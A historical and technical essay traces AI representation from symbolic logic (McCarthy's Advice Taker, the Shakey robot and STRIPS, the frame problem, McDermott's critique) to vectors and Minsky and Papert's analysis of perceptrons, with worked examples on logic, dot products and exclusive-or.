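# From Symbols to Vectors in AI: McCarthy, Minsky and Marr to Large Language Models

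## Symbols, propositions and vectors

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that seem to require thought, such as proving a theorem, recognising a face or answering a question. Every such machine must represent information internally, and two forms of representation have dominated the field. From the 1950s to the 1980s, many researchers wrote knowledge as discrete symbols and gave the computer explicit rules for combining them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, represent information as long lists of numbers, learned in training from data and transformed by arithmetic.

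Both forms date from the early decades of AI. In a 1983 passage quoted in *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind*, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, described an early split in the field. Some researchers described intelligent systems with continuous variables, using differential equations, networks and statistics, while others described them with computer programs and, later, with the symbols that programs work on. In *The Deep Learning Revolution in AI*, Lappin (2025) likewise counts neural networks and probabilistic methods among the approaches of the first decades, alongside grammars and logics. In the move from symbols to vectors, therefore, one existing tradition replaced another as the leading one in the field.

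The common summary that early AI meant symbols and rules fits John McCarthy well, David Marr in part and Marvin Minsky poorly. McCarthy, who created the programming language LISP, wanted a machine to hold its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and act on what it could deduce from them. He proposed a program called the Advice Taker that would work this way. Marr, a British neuroscientist who moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1970s, worked out how a visual system could get from light intensities to a symbolic description of a scene. Minsky, who started the AI group at MIT with McCarthy, criticised both simple neural networks and the reliance on logic.

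### Symbols, propositions and rules

In this history, a symbol is a discrete item that a program can only identify as the same as, or different from, another item. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) explains the idea through games. In peg solitaire, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. Each peg is either in a given hole or not, and its colour and weight don't affect which moves are legal. Haugeland then describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that looks nothing like solitaire but is the same game, because every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other. The material doesn't matter as long as this pattern is preserved, so a computer can play either. Chess adds different types of piece. A fancy set may have eight pawns with different faces, but they are interchangeable because the rules allow them all the same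 moves. Two occurrences of one symbol are the same in this sense.

Symbols can be put together into propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines a statement as a declarative sentence that can be true or false, and uses "proposition" for the same thing. For a computer, the proposition also has to be in a formal language, as a structure of symbols. Let P stand for "the battery is flat" and Q for "the lamp is dark". The structure "if P then Q" is then a third proposition, and logicians count it as false in only one situation, where P is true and Q is false:

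| P: the battery is flat | Q: the lamp is dark | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

If a program has stored "if P then Q" and also P, the rule called modus ponens lets it add Q. Both stored propositions are true only in the top row of the table, and Q is true there too. Modus ponens is therefore truth-preserving: it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The reverse inference, from "if P then Q" and Q to P, can fail. In the third row, the conditional is true and the lamp is dark, but the battery is fine (perhaps the bulb has blown).

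To apply modus ponens, the program finds an expression of the shape "if α then β", finds another that matches α symbol for symbol, and writes down β. These steps require no information about lamps. They would also work if P stood for "Paris is in France" or for nothing at all, which is why such a rule is said to depend only on form. One rule can cover an unlimited number of propositions because, as Haugeland points out for algebra, all the formulas are built systematically from a small stock of letters and signs.

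Modus ponens ignores the internal structure of the propositions P and Q, but other inferences depend on that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Truth* (2006) gives the example that if Drasha is a cat and all cats are mysterious, then Drasha is mysterious. With letters in place of the words, the pattern is that if *a* is a P and all Ps are Q, then *a* is Q. McCarthy's chosen language, the predicate calculus, can express such patterns. It is the standard formal logic of objects, their properties and relations, with "all" and "some". Philosophers disagree about what determines the logical form of an English sentence. A programmer can avoid that dispute by working in a formal language whose grammar determines the form of every expression, though somebody still has to translate the English.

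This is attractive for AI because a machine that only compares and copies shapes will never go from truth to falsehood if its rules are truth-preserving. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Haugeland's remark that if you take care of the syntax, "the semantics will take care of itself". But false premises can still yield false conclusions. The machine also depends on exact matching. If someone enters "the battery is empty" as a new symbol R, the program cannot conclude anything about the lamp until someone adds "if R then P".

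### Vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on graph paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A vector of a thousand numbers cannot be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose five words have the following vectors. The numbers are invented, whereas a real system would learn them. The other columns compare each word with "Tuesday".

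| Word | Vector | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | (4, 1) | 17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Thursday | (4, 2) | 18 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Friday | (5, 2) | 22 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| lemon | (1, 4) | 8 | 4.24 | 0.47 |
| plum | (2, 5) | 13 | 4.47 | 0.59 |

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of their products position by position, so for Tuesday and Thursday it is 4 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 18. It is large when two arrows are long and point in similar directions. Friday has a larger dot product with Tuesday than Tuesday has with itself, simply because Friday's arrow is longer. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths removes this effect and leaves the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated by Pythagoras' theorem. Tuesday and lemon differ by 3 in each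 position, so the distance between them is the square root of 9 + 9, or about 4.24. Cosine and distance can rank words differently, since plum is farther from Tuesday than lemon is but closer to it in direction.

The days form a cluster, a group of points that lie nearer to one another than to the rest. No two days are more than 1.41 apart, while every fruit is at least 3.6 from every day. A straight line can also divide the two groups. The dot product of a word's vector with (1, −1) is the word's first number minus its second. This gives 3 for Tuesday and Friday, 2 for Thursday, and −3 for both lemon and plum. The points that give 0 form a diagonal line with the days on one side and the fruits on the other. In three dimensions the boundary is a flat plane, and mathematicians call the equivalent in any number of dimensions a hyperplane, the set of all points whose dot product with a fixed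 vector equals a fixed number.

This calculation is most of what a simple artificial neuron does. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a function to the total, such as "output 1 if the total is above 0". With (1, −1) as its weights, the neuron would detect days.

When the same words are represented as symbols, a program that tests whether Tuesday and Thursday are the same symbol gets the answer "different", and it gets the same answer for Tuesday and lemon. Numbering the symbols would not help, since symbol 17 is no more like symbol 18 than like symbol 5,000. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) write that a symbol in the logical tradition has no meaningful internal structure and gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, whereas vectors have a "rich similarity structure". They see automatic generalisation as the main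 benefit of vectors. If Tuesday and Thursday have similar vectors, they have similar effects on everything the network computes next, so much of what the network learns about one carries over to the other without further training.

A logician can answer part of this. A programmer can add the propositions that Tuesday is a day and that Thursday is a day, and any rule about days then covers both. This makes the similarity explicit, but someone has to think of it first. Sometimes it is also unhelpful to treat similar things as nearly the same. If a train runs only on Tuesdays, a passenger needs a system that treats Thursday as a different day.

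### Graded numbers on discrete machines

The hand of a clock moves continuously, so between any two positions there is another. Reading the clock to the nearest minute turns that graded (or analogue) quantity into one of a fixed set of discrete values. *The Computational Theory of Mind* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between geometric figures drawn with ruler and compass, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and the discrete strings of digits in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

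By that test, today's neural networks are not strictly continuous. They run almost entirely on digital computers, which store each value in a fixed number of bits, although textbooks describe the values as real numbers. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 different values, so a language model is "continuous" only in the sense that its values are finely graded.

A symbol-processing machine can run a neural network, and a neural network can also process symbols. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts studied networks of idealised neurons that act as logic gates. For example, a unit with two inputs that can each be 0 or 1 computes "and" if both weights are 1 and it outputs 1 only when the total exceeds 1.5. A single active input gives a total of only 1, so the unit outputs 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical and neural computation are overlapping traditions,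 and that it is often unclear what theorists mean when they call a computation symbolic.

In practice, symbols and graded quantities differ in how a system uses its stored patterns. The bits that encode 0.51 and 0.52 are as discrete as any two letters. A program uses them as symbols if it only tests them for equality, and as graded quantities if it multiplies them by weights and adds the results, so that the small difference between them has a small effect.

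### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Herbert Simon, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the boldest claim for symbols in their lecture for computing's Turing Award, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). The paper defines a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions, along with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Expressions are structures made of symbols, which are physical patterns. The definition also requires designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out.

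Newell and Simon's symbols are more than pieces in a game, because they can designate other structures. They describe formal logic, a game played with "meaningless tokens", as one stage on the way to this idea. They place the decisive step in 1956 with list processing, a programming technique in which an item in memory holds the address of another structure and so gives access to it. Colleagues used to ask them which list finally held the data, but there was no such list, only symbols that designated other symbol structures. McCarthy's LISP turned the technique into a formal system of its own.

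Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." Sufficient means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence, by which they mean roughly the scope of human action. Necessary means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They present this as an empirical generalisation that could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency is two decades of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some natural language. For necessity, they rely on psychological studies in which symbol-processing programs modelled how people solve problems. They add that there was no specific rival hypothesis, since they found both behaviourism and Gestalt psychology too vague.

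That last piece of evidence has weakened the most. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the hypothesis with language models, which represent information as vectors and have no explicit store of symbols like that of SOAR, an influential symbolic model of human cognition. Even GPT-3, an early model, could solve school mathematics problems by writing out steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. Psychologists had long taken the ability to recombine familiar parts into new thoughts as a sign of symbols in the mind. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability alone no longer establishes that the mind uses symbols, because neural networks now show much of it. They also observe that these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems.

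Whether this refutes the claim of necessity depends on what counts as a symbol system. A defender could reply that a language model runs on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols. But so does a program that forecasts the weather, and Newell and Simon meant to say something specific about how intelligent systems are organised. A better defence is that the vectors implement symbol-like structure at a higher level of description, as logic gates implement a program. Philosophers call this position implementationist connectionism, to distinguish it from eliminative connectionism, which holds that networks replace symbols altogether. Deciding between the two requires looking inside the networks. None of this affects the claim of sufficiency, because the success of one design does not show that another must fail.

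### Where graded input becomes discrete

Systems as different as McCarthy's logic, Marr's theory of vision and a language model can be compared by where graded input becomes discrete and what operations then act on the result.

If the lamp has a sensor that reports brightness between 0 and 1, two programs could use the reading in different ways to decide whether to call a technician. The first stores the proposition "the lamp is dark" if the reading is below a cut-off of 0.1. It then applies logical rules to the proposition, so a reading of 0.09 has the same effect as one of 0.01. The second program multiplies the reading by a weight, adds weighted readings of the battery's voltage and temperature, and applies a cut-off only to the total. Both programs end in a discrete decision to call or not to call. But at a brightness of 0.11, the first program never stores its proposition, however low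 the voltage is, while in the second a very low voltage can still move the total past the cut-off.

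## Acting by deduction in McCarthy's Advice Taker and the robot Shakey

John McCarthy proposed that intelligent machines in general should store sentences, such as "the lamp is dark", and reason from them. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) set out the design of his Advice Taker, which would also carry out any conclusion that was a command. He presented the idea in November 1958 at a conference in Teddington, England, before he had started to program it. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California later built a robot, Shakey, on similar principles. Shakey had to get some of its sentences from a television camera, and its programs had to keep them up to date as it moved.

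### Why McCarthy preferred sentences to nerve nets

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already learned in a narrow sense, by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position. But no method of the time could discover an abstract principle of play, such as "the opposition", which concerns who has the advantage of the move late in a game. McCarthy thought a machine was unlikely to discover an abstraction that it couldn't represent fairly simply, and he knew of no way to express abstractions except in language. He concluded that a program can learn only what it is capable of being told, so he decided to work first on programs that could be told things.

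As an alternative, McCarthy considered having a machine try out arbitrary behaviours, in the form of Turing machines, ordinary programs or "nerve nets", networks of idealised neurons like those of McCulloch and Pitts. One difficulty is that interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones. Even a device with ten on/off inputs and a single on/off output can behave in 2¹⁰²⁴ different ways, a number with 309 digits.

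McCarthy gave more weight to another difficulty, that small, interesting changes in behaviour cannot be expressed simply in a net. Changing one word in one sentence can send the Advice Taker to the station instead of the airport. In a net, the same change might involve many connections, with nothing to show which ones. McCarthy imagined an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints. A mutation would usually produce a wart, or parts that did not meet. He admitted that real genes allow small changes with interesting effects, but found it hard to see how.

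The point about rarity applies to a machine that tries out nets more or less blindly. Later networks avoid this problem because their training procedure calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. The point about small changes holds up better, because training still alters many weights in response to many examples, where the Advice Taker would need one sentence. A language model can also follow a new one-sentence instruction, but only after this kind of training.

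McCarthy also compared declarative sentences, which describe a situation, with the imperative instructions of an ordinary program. A machine carries out imperatives faster because the programmer has already laid out the procedure. The meaning of declarative sentences depends much less on their order and on the machine's current state, so a person can add one later without knowing how the program works. Declarative sentences also have logical consequences, which McCarthy used to define common sense. A program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

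### The airport problem

In McCarthy's example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to go to the airport. The car is also at home. Five premises give the locations, with "I" standing for the person: at(I,desk), at(desk,home), at(car,home), at(home,county) and at(airport,county). Another premise makes "at" transitive, so that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.

Two rules cover movement. The commas mean "and", and the arrow means "if … then".

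walkable(x), at(I,y), at(y,x), at(z,x) → can(go(y,z,walking))

drivable(x), at(I,car), at(car,y), at(y,x), at(z,x) → can(go(y,z,driving))

The person can walk from y to z if both places are in a walkable area x and the person is at y. The person can drive from y to z if both places are in a drivable area, the car is at y, and the person is at the car. McCarthy supplied the facts walkable(home) and drivable(county). He also supplied the rule did(go(x,y,z)) → at(I,y), which means that a person who has gone from x to y is then at y. The goal is want(at(I,airport)).

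The remaining premises apply to almost any problem of this sort. They use the predicate canachult(x,y,z), which means that when x is true, the person can perform action y, which ultimately makes z true. One premise produces such a statement for a single action, and another combines two of these statements into one about a sequence of actions, which McCarthy wrote as prog(y,u). Under the final premise, if x is true and a sequence starting with y leads from x to the goal, the program should do y.

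McCarthy expected the system to need only one rule of inference, combining modus ponens with substitution for variables. In the walking rule, for instance, the program can substitute home for x, desk for y and car for z. Three of the four conditions then match stored premises symbol for symbol, and the program can drop them. This leaves step 1 in the table. Combining the two operations keeps the machine from filling its memory with special cases. The example contains six names, so the walking rule alone has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 instances, nearly all of them useless.

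| Step | Derived proposition | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(I,desk) → can(go(desk,car,walking)) | walking rule and locations |
| 2 | at(I,car) → can(go(home,airport,driving)) | driving rule and locations |
| 3 | did(go(desk,car,walking)) → at(I,car) | result of a trip |
| 4 | did(go(home,airport,driving)) → at(I,airport) | result of a trip |
| 5 | canachult(at(I,desk), go(desk,car,walking), at(I,car)) | steps 1 and 3 |
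| 6 | canachult(at(I,car), go(home,airport,driving), at(I,airport)) | steps 2 and 4 |
| 7 | canachult(at(I,desk), prog(go(desk,car,walking), go(home,airport,driving)), at(I,airport)) | steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | do(go(desk,car,walking)) | step 7, at(I,desk) and the goal |

Step 8 is a command, so the program obeys it. To deduce the drive as well, the program would have to treat a single action as a one-step sequence, and McCarthy had not yet worked out how to make it do that.

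All the input is already discrete when the deduction starts. McCarthy assumed that a routine would return at(I,desk) for the question "where am I?" but did not describe how. That routine would have to determine how near the desk a person must be to count as "at" it.

### Choosing the premises

The deduction routine would at first write down every one-step consequence of a list of premises. Applying it to everything the program knew would take too long. McCarthy placed the program's intelligence, "if any", in the procedures that choose the premises.

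To make the choice possible, the program would store its knowledge in "property lists", one for each object. McCarthy defined an object as anything about which the program has information beyond what follows from the form of its name. He wrote that the number 3812 is not an object for most people, but 1776 is for most Americans, because they associate it with the American Revolution.

In the airport problem, the program first looks for anything filed under want(at(I,airport)). If it finds nothing, it tries the more general want(at(I,x)), which leads to the rules about walking, driving and the results of trips. It then goes to want(x), which holds the general rules of action. It collects the locations by starting from the desk and the airport and working up to larger places. McCarthy only sketched this procedure and left a formal version to a later paper.

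### Bar-Hillel's objections

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told the conference that McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He took "at" to mean something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", which is not transitive, since otherwise everything would be in the neighbourhood of everything else. He thought the decisive question was how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the relevant ones, and McCarthy had put this off. Bar-Hillel also denied that "walk to your car" followed from the premises in any serious sense. A taxi might be cheaper, or the person might cancel the flight. The premises also left out the time, the distance and the speed of the car. He said a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

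Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, objected to Bar-Hillel's test. He thought the program should be judged by whether McCarthy could get it to work, and said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises.

McCarthy replied that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a part of it. He intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He had left out sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because a machine would need one for every trip between two places, or 9,900 for 100 places, and he thought it would be cheating to start with them. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he believed the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small one.

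The complaint about transitivity matters little, because none of the eight steps uses that premise. The taxi is a bigger problem, because McCarthy's final premise lets the program deduce that it should carry out any sequence of actions that leads to the goal. If someone added facts about taxis, the program would deduce both that it should walk to the car and that it should phone for a taxi. When McCarthy rewrote the example in *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), he acknowledged that the new axioms still led to a recommendation for every action that would achieve the goal.

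### How Shakey turned pictures into statements

SRI worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972 and completed a second, more powerful version in 1971. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the team's reports on that version. Shakey was a motorised vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" switches that detected collisions. A large computer controlled it by radio. The team made the surroundings easy to see rather than do extensive research on vision. The boxes and wedges had flat faces painted plain red, grey or white, the walls were pale with a dark strip at floor level, and the lighting produced almost no shadows.

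The computer received each picture as a square grid of brightness values, with 32 possible levels of grey. A routine called LOBLOC used the picture to find an object's exact position when the computer already had a rough one. It aimed the camera and took a coarse picture. It used the stored positions of the walls to calculate where the wall met the floor in the picture, and erased everything above that line. It divided the rest into small regions and merged neighbouring ones. It then scored each remaining region by its area, its brightness, how low it lay in the picture and the ratio of its squared perimeter to its area, and treated the region with the best score as the floor.

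LOBLOC used similar scores to choose the object's visible faces from the neighbouring regions. It traced the edge where these faces met the floor and located up to three corners. Since the object stood on the floor, it could convert the corners' positions in the picture into positions in the room.

Graded input becomes discrete when LOBLOC chooses a region. Before that, a slightly brighter or larger region gets a slightly different score. Afterwards, a region either is the floor or is not, and the robot's world model doesn't record how close the runner-up's score was.

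Shakey's model was a collection of statements in the predicate calculus. INROOM(BOX2,RCLK), for example, meant that box 2 was in the room with a clock on the wall. AT gave an object's coordinates in feet, and DAT gave their probable error. The same model supplied graded quantities to the route-finder and symbols to the planner. The route-finder treated each object as a circle and used the coordinates to calculate straight paths that just cleared the obstacles. To plan how to fetch a box from another room, the planner needed only the symbols for rooms, doors and boxes, and a difference of half a foot in an object's position didn't affect the plan.

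The conversion from pictures could introduce errors. One routine checked whether a path was clear by looking for changes in brightness, but at steep camera angles it mistook the texture of the floor tiles for an obstacle. The robot's estimate of its position also became less certain as it moved. When the possible error exceeded a tolerance, Shakey photographed a doorway or the corner of a room and corrected the model.

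### A plan in two steps

Shakey's planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in *STRIPS* while they were still programming it. In STRIPS, each action has a precondition, which is a formula that must follow from the model before the robot can act. It also has a delete list of statements that may no longer be true afterwards, and an add list of statements that the action makes true.

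| Action | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d,r1,r2): go through door d from r1 to r2 | robot in r1; d connects r1 to r2 | robot's old room | INROOM(ROBOT,r2) |
| PUSHTHRU(b,d,r1,r2): push b through door d from r1 to r2 | robot and b in r1; d connects r1 to r2 | old rooms of robot and b | INROOM(ROBOT,r2), INROOM(b,r2) |

In Nilsson's example, the robot is in room R1, BOX1 is in room R2, and door D1 connects the rooms. The goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the model and fails. It then looks for an action whose add list would let the proof continue, and finds that PUSHTHRU can add INROOM(BOX1,R1).

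The precondition of that action becomes a new goal. The box is already in R2, and D1 leads from R2 to R1, so only INROOM(ROBOT,R2) is missing. GOTHRU can add it, and GOTHRU's precondition already follows from the model. STRIPS applies GOTHRU(D1,R1,R2) to the model, which removes INROOM(ROBOT,R1) and adds INROOM(ROBOT,R2). STRIPS can then prove the precondition for pushing, and applying PUSHTHRU(BOX1,D1,R2,R1) puts both the robot and the box in R1. These two actions are the plan, which STRIPS has found before the robot moves.

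Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and checked the model after every action. It could repeat an earlier step to correct an error, skip a step that had become unnecessary by chance, or return the problem to STRIPS. In one experiment the model started with 170 statements, and an operator typed an English command to block a certain doorway with box 2. STRIPS produced a plan of five actions in a general form, with variables for the rooms, doors and box, so that the system could store the plan and reuse it elsewhere.

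Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call the robot a seminal contribution to AI, although Nilsson himself is a co-author. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) is less enthusiastic in *Shakey the robot*, writing that on a very good day it could, over a period of hours, form and carry out a plan to move around and push blocks.

### The frame problem

STRIPS uses deduction only to test whether a statement follows from a single model. It gets from one model to the next by editing lists, which is not a logical inference. Nilsson and Fikes took this step out of the logic because of a difficulty already present in the airport problem. After the walk, the Advice Taker can deduce at(I,car), but at(I,desk) is still among its premises because a rule of inference can only add sentences.

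McCarthy's remedy was the situation calculus, which he developed in the 1960s. In it, each statement about something that can change specifies the situation in which it is true. In the 1983 version of the airport problem, holds(at(I,desk),s0) means that the person is at the desk in the initial situation s0, and result(walk-to(car),s0) is the situation after the walk. The person can be at the desk in one situation and at the car in the other without contradiction.

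The car was at home in s0, and it obviously stays there while its owner walks to it, but no premise so far implies that it does. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for each kind of fact that an action leaves unchanged. This need to specify everything that does not change is called the frame problem.

An earlier planner by Cordell Green used axioms of this kind. Under one of them, an object at x in state s is still at x after the robot goes from y to z. With 10 actions and 30 kinds of fact, a programmer might have to write nearly 300 such axioms. The program might also have to prove after every move that an object was still where it had been. Green's planner was also slow because it combined the search for a sequence of actions with the search for proofs about each situation.

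STRIPS assumes that an action changes only what its lists mention. The lists for going through a door do not mention boxes, so the boxes stay where they were. This assumption can cause errors when one fact depends on others. Suppose the model includes the statement that two boxes are next to each other, derived from their coordinates. If the robot pushes one box away, the delete list removes that box's old coordinates but may not mention the derived statement. STRIPS therefore stores each derived statement with the basic statements that support it, and checks that these are all still in the model before using it.

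McCarthy represented change within the logic. In *Axioms for the airport problem* he added a clause to the rule for walking so that other things stay where they are. He called it ad hoc because it gave the right answer here but did not belong in a general database of common-sense facts. For a general solution he looked to circumscription, a formal way of assuming that a rule has no more exceptions than the known facts require.

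### Conclusions that deduction cannot withdraw

Circumscription is a form of non-monotonic reasoning. Ordinary deduction is monotonic, which means that new premises never remove an old conclusion. If a conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true, it is also true in those where a further statement is true as well.

Suppose the Advice Taker has deduced that a person at the car can drive to the airport, and someone then adds that snow has closed the roads. The old deduction is still valid, so the program keeps its conclusion unless someone removes or qualifies the premise drivable(county). Nobody could write all the qualifications in advance, since roads also flood, batteries go flat and keys get lost. Researchers call this the qualification problem.

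With non-monotonic reasoning, a program can conclude that the roads are drivable unless it has information to the contrary. When it learns about the snow, it withdraws the conclusion. The same approach offers a solution to the frame problem, because the program can assume that things stay the same unless it has evidence that they have changed.

Critics soon found a case in which this assumption was not enough. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred. The natural conclusion is that Fred dies. But a logic that only keeps the number of exceptions low also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that Fred survives. Each outcome involves exactly one exception, since either Fred stops being alive or the gun stops being loaded. Counting exceptions therefore does not rule out either outcome. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy reported that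 his group had produced two formalisms that solved the problem by giving earlier events suitable priority. He expected critics to come up with more such cases, some of which might take years to solve.

### McDermott's critique and the logicists' defence

Drew McDermott of Yale University helped develop non-monotonic logic before he turned against the logical approach in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). His main complaint was that very few interesting inferences are deductions. In one of his examples, a person sees an empty soda cup and infers that someone drank the soda. That is probably true, but the soda could have leaked out, so the evidence does not guarantee the conclusion. McDermott also rejected six possible defences of the approach, whose supporters were known as logicists.

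McCarthy agreed that the inference about the cup involves more than deduction, but he thought deduction was an essential part of it. Similarly, he held that planning within a model of the situation is very much like proving that the plan will work, but that judging whether the model fits the world requires other kinds of reasoning. Shakey's design followed this division, with STRIPS proving things about the model, and the vision routines and PLANEX keeping the model consistent with the room.

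A draft reply in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), changes the question to which inferences a machine can usefully make by deduction. Someone who has never studied geometry may see intuitively that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and deductive geometry can prove it. Likewise, nobody could deduce what a program in ALGOL does until researchers had given the programming language a formal semantics. The draft predicts that common-sense physics will also become deductive after years of slow work. Proof checkers, which verify every step of a mathematical argument, show how far deduction can go once a subject has been formalized. But triangles and programming languages have exact definitions, and it is less clear that the everyday causes of an empty cup can have them too.

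Many of McDermott's readers sided with him. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with his observations. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had not gone far enough in describing the problems with logic. Minsky, whom McCarthy had named in 1958 as his partner in designing the Advice Taker, had also long criticized logic by then.

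The best argument for logic is that it can handle incomplete knowledge. Moore (1982) argued that only systems based on logic and deduction had so far done so. Shakey's model could include the statement that box 2 was in one of two rooms, without specifying which. A map that shows each box at one point cannot express this. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, added that in some other formal languages, one could not state that all members of a class have a property without listing them. He also repeated McCarthy's point that a machine can use declarative knowledge for purposes its designer never foresaw.

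Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, gave logicists much of the credit for establishing declarative knowledge in AI, but argued that their account fails when beliefs conflict, because a program can deduce anything from a contradiction. Suppose a program concludes from one camera picture that the car is at home and from another that it is not. From "the car is at home" it can deduce "the car is at home or the moon is made of cheese". Since the car is not at home, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. Each step is valid, so the fault lies in the premises, but any machine that learns from perception will sometimes have contradictory ones. Birnbaum concluded that AI needs a graded notion of coherence, so that one error does not make a whole body of knowledge meaningless.

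McCarthy answered his critics that logic had no serious competitor. In his notes on McDermott, he wrote that beating the logicists would require a much better method that was not "just logic in disguise". He was willing to bet that anyone who devised a new formalism for general common-sense knowledge in communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic.

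## Minsky's case against simple neural networks and against logic

By the 1970s, Marvin Minsky, McCarthy's partner on the Advice Taker, thought logic was a poor basis for common sense. He had also spent years studying the best-known neural network of the time. He and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, proved that simple versions of it could not recognise some simple patterns.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

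The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns to recognise patterns. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed an abstract version of it. The input is a picture on a grid of squares, each black or white. A set of simple tests, φ₁ to φₙ, each look at some of the squares and return 1 or 0. Like the simple neuron that separated days from fruits, the perceptron computes a weighted total of these results. It answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold θ:

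α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ > θ

Minsky and Papert illustrate this with a seesaw that has seven equally spaced places for pebbles. Test *i* returns 1 if place *i* has a pebble, and its weight is *i* − 4, so the weights run from −3 to 3. With pebbles at places 1, 6 and 7, the total is −3 + 2 + 3 = 2. This is above the threshold of 0, so the perceptron correctly classifies the seesaw as tipping to the right.

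The tests and the final answer are discrete, and the only graded quantity is the weighted total between them. A feedback procedure sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. After each wrong answer, the procedure moves the weights in the direction that would have helped, and a theorem guarantees that it will eventually find correct weights if any exist. Minsky and Papert wanted to know which patterns have such weights.

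### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights α and β and threshold θ. It would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | α > θ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | β > θ |
| 1 | 1 | no | α + β ≤ θ |

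Adding the two "yes" conditions gives α + β > 2θ. Adding the two "no" conditions gives α + β ≤ 2θ. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such weights exist. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) list the corresponding inequalities for the opposite function, which is 1 when the inputs are the same.

The four cases are also the corners of a square, with ● for "yes" and ○ for "no":

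```
second input
  1 |   ●           ○
    |
    |
  0 |   ○           ●
    +--------------------
        0           1    first input
```

If a straight line separated the ● points from the ○ points, the centre of the square would be on the ● side, because it lies halfway between the two ● points. But it also lies halfway between the two ○ points, so it would have to be on the ○ side as well. This is impossible, so the two groups are not linearly separable.

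A perceptron can solve the problem if one of its tests uses both inputs. For inputs x and y, the product xy is 1 only when both are 1, and x + y − 2xy is above 0 in exactly the two "yes" cases. What a perceptron can compute therefore depends on how much of the picture each test may cover.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Their main results apply to perceptrons in which each test depends either on no more than a fixed number of squares or only on squares within a fixed distance of one another. Without such a restriction, a single test could compute the answer from the whole picture, so there would be nothing to prove.

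Exclusive-or is the smallest interesting case of parity, which is whether the number of black squares is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of a picture only if at least one test looks at every square. Parity does not depend on which squares are black, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the squares leaves the answers unchanged. The weighted total then depends only on the number of black squares, *m*. If no test looks at more than *k* squares, this total is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. For a picture of *n* squares, the polynomial must change from "no" at 0 to "yes" at 1, back to "no" at 2, and so on, for a total of *n* changes. A polynomial of degree *k* can make at most *k* such changes, so *k* must be at least *n*.

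The weights also become very large. Suppose each test checks whether all the squares in some group are black, and the totals for odd and even pictures differ by at least 2. The average weight for groups of 20 squares must then be larger than 2²⁰, which is about a million.

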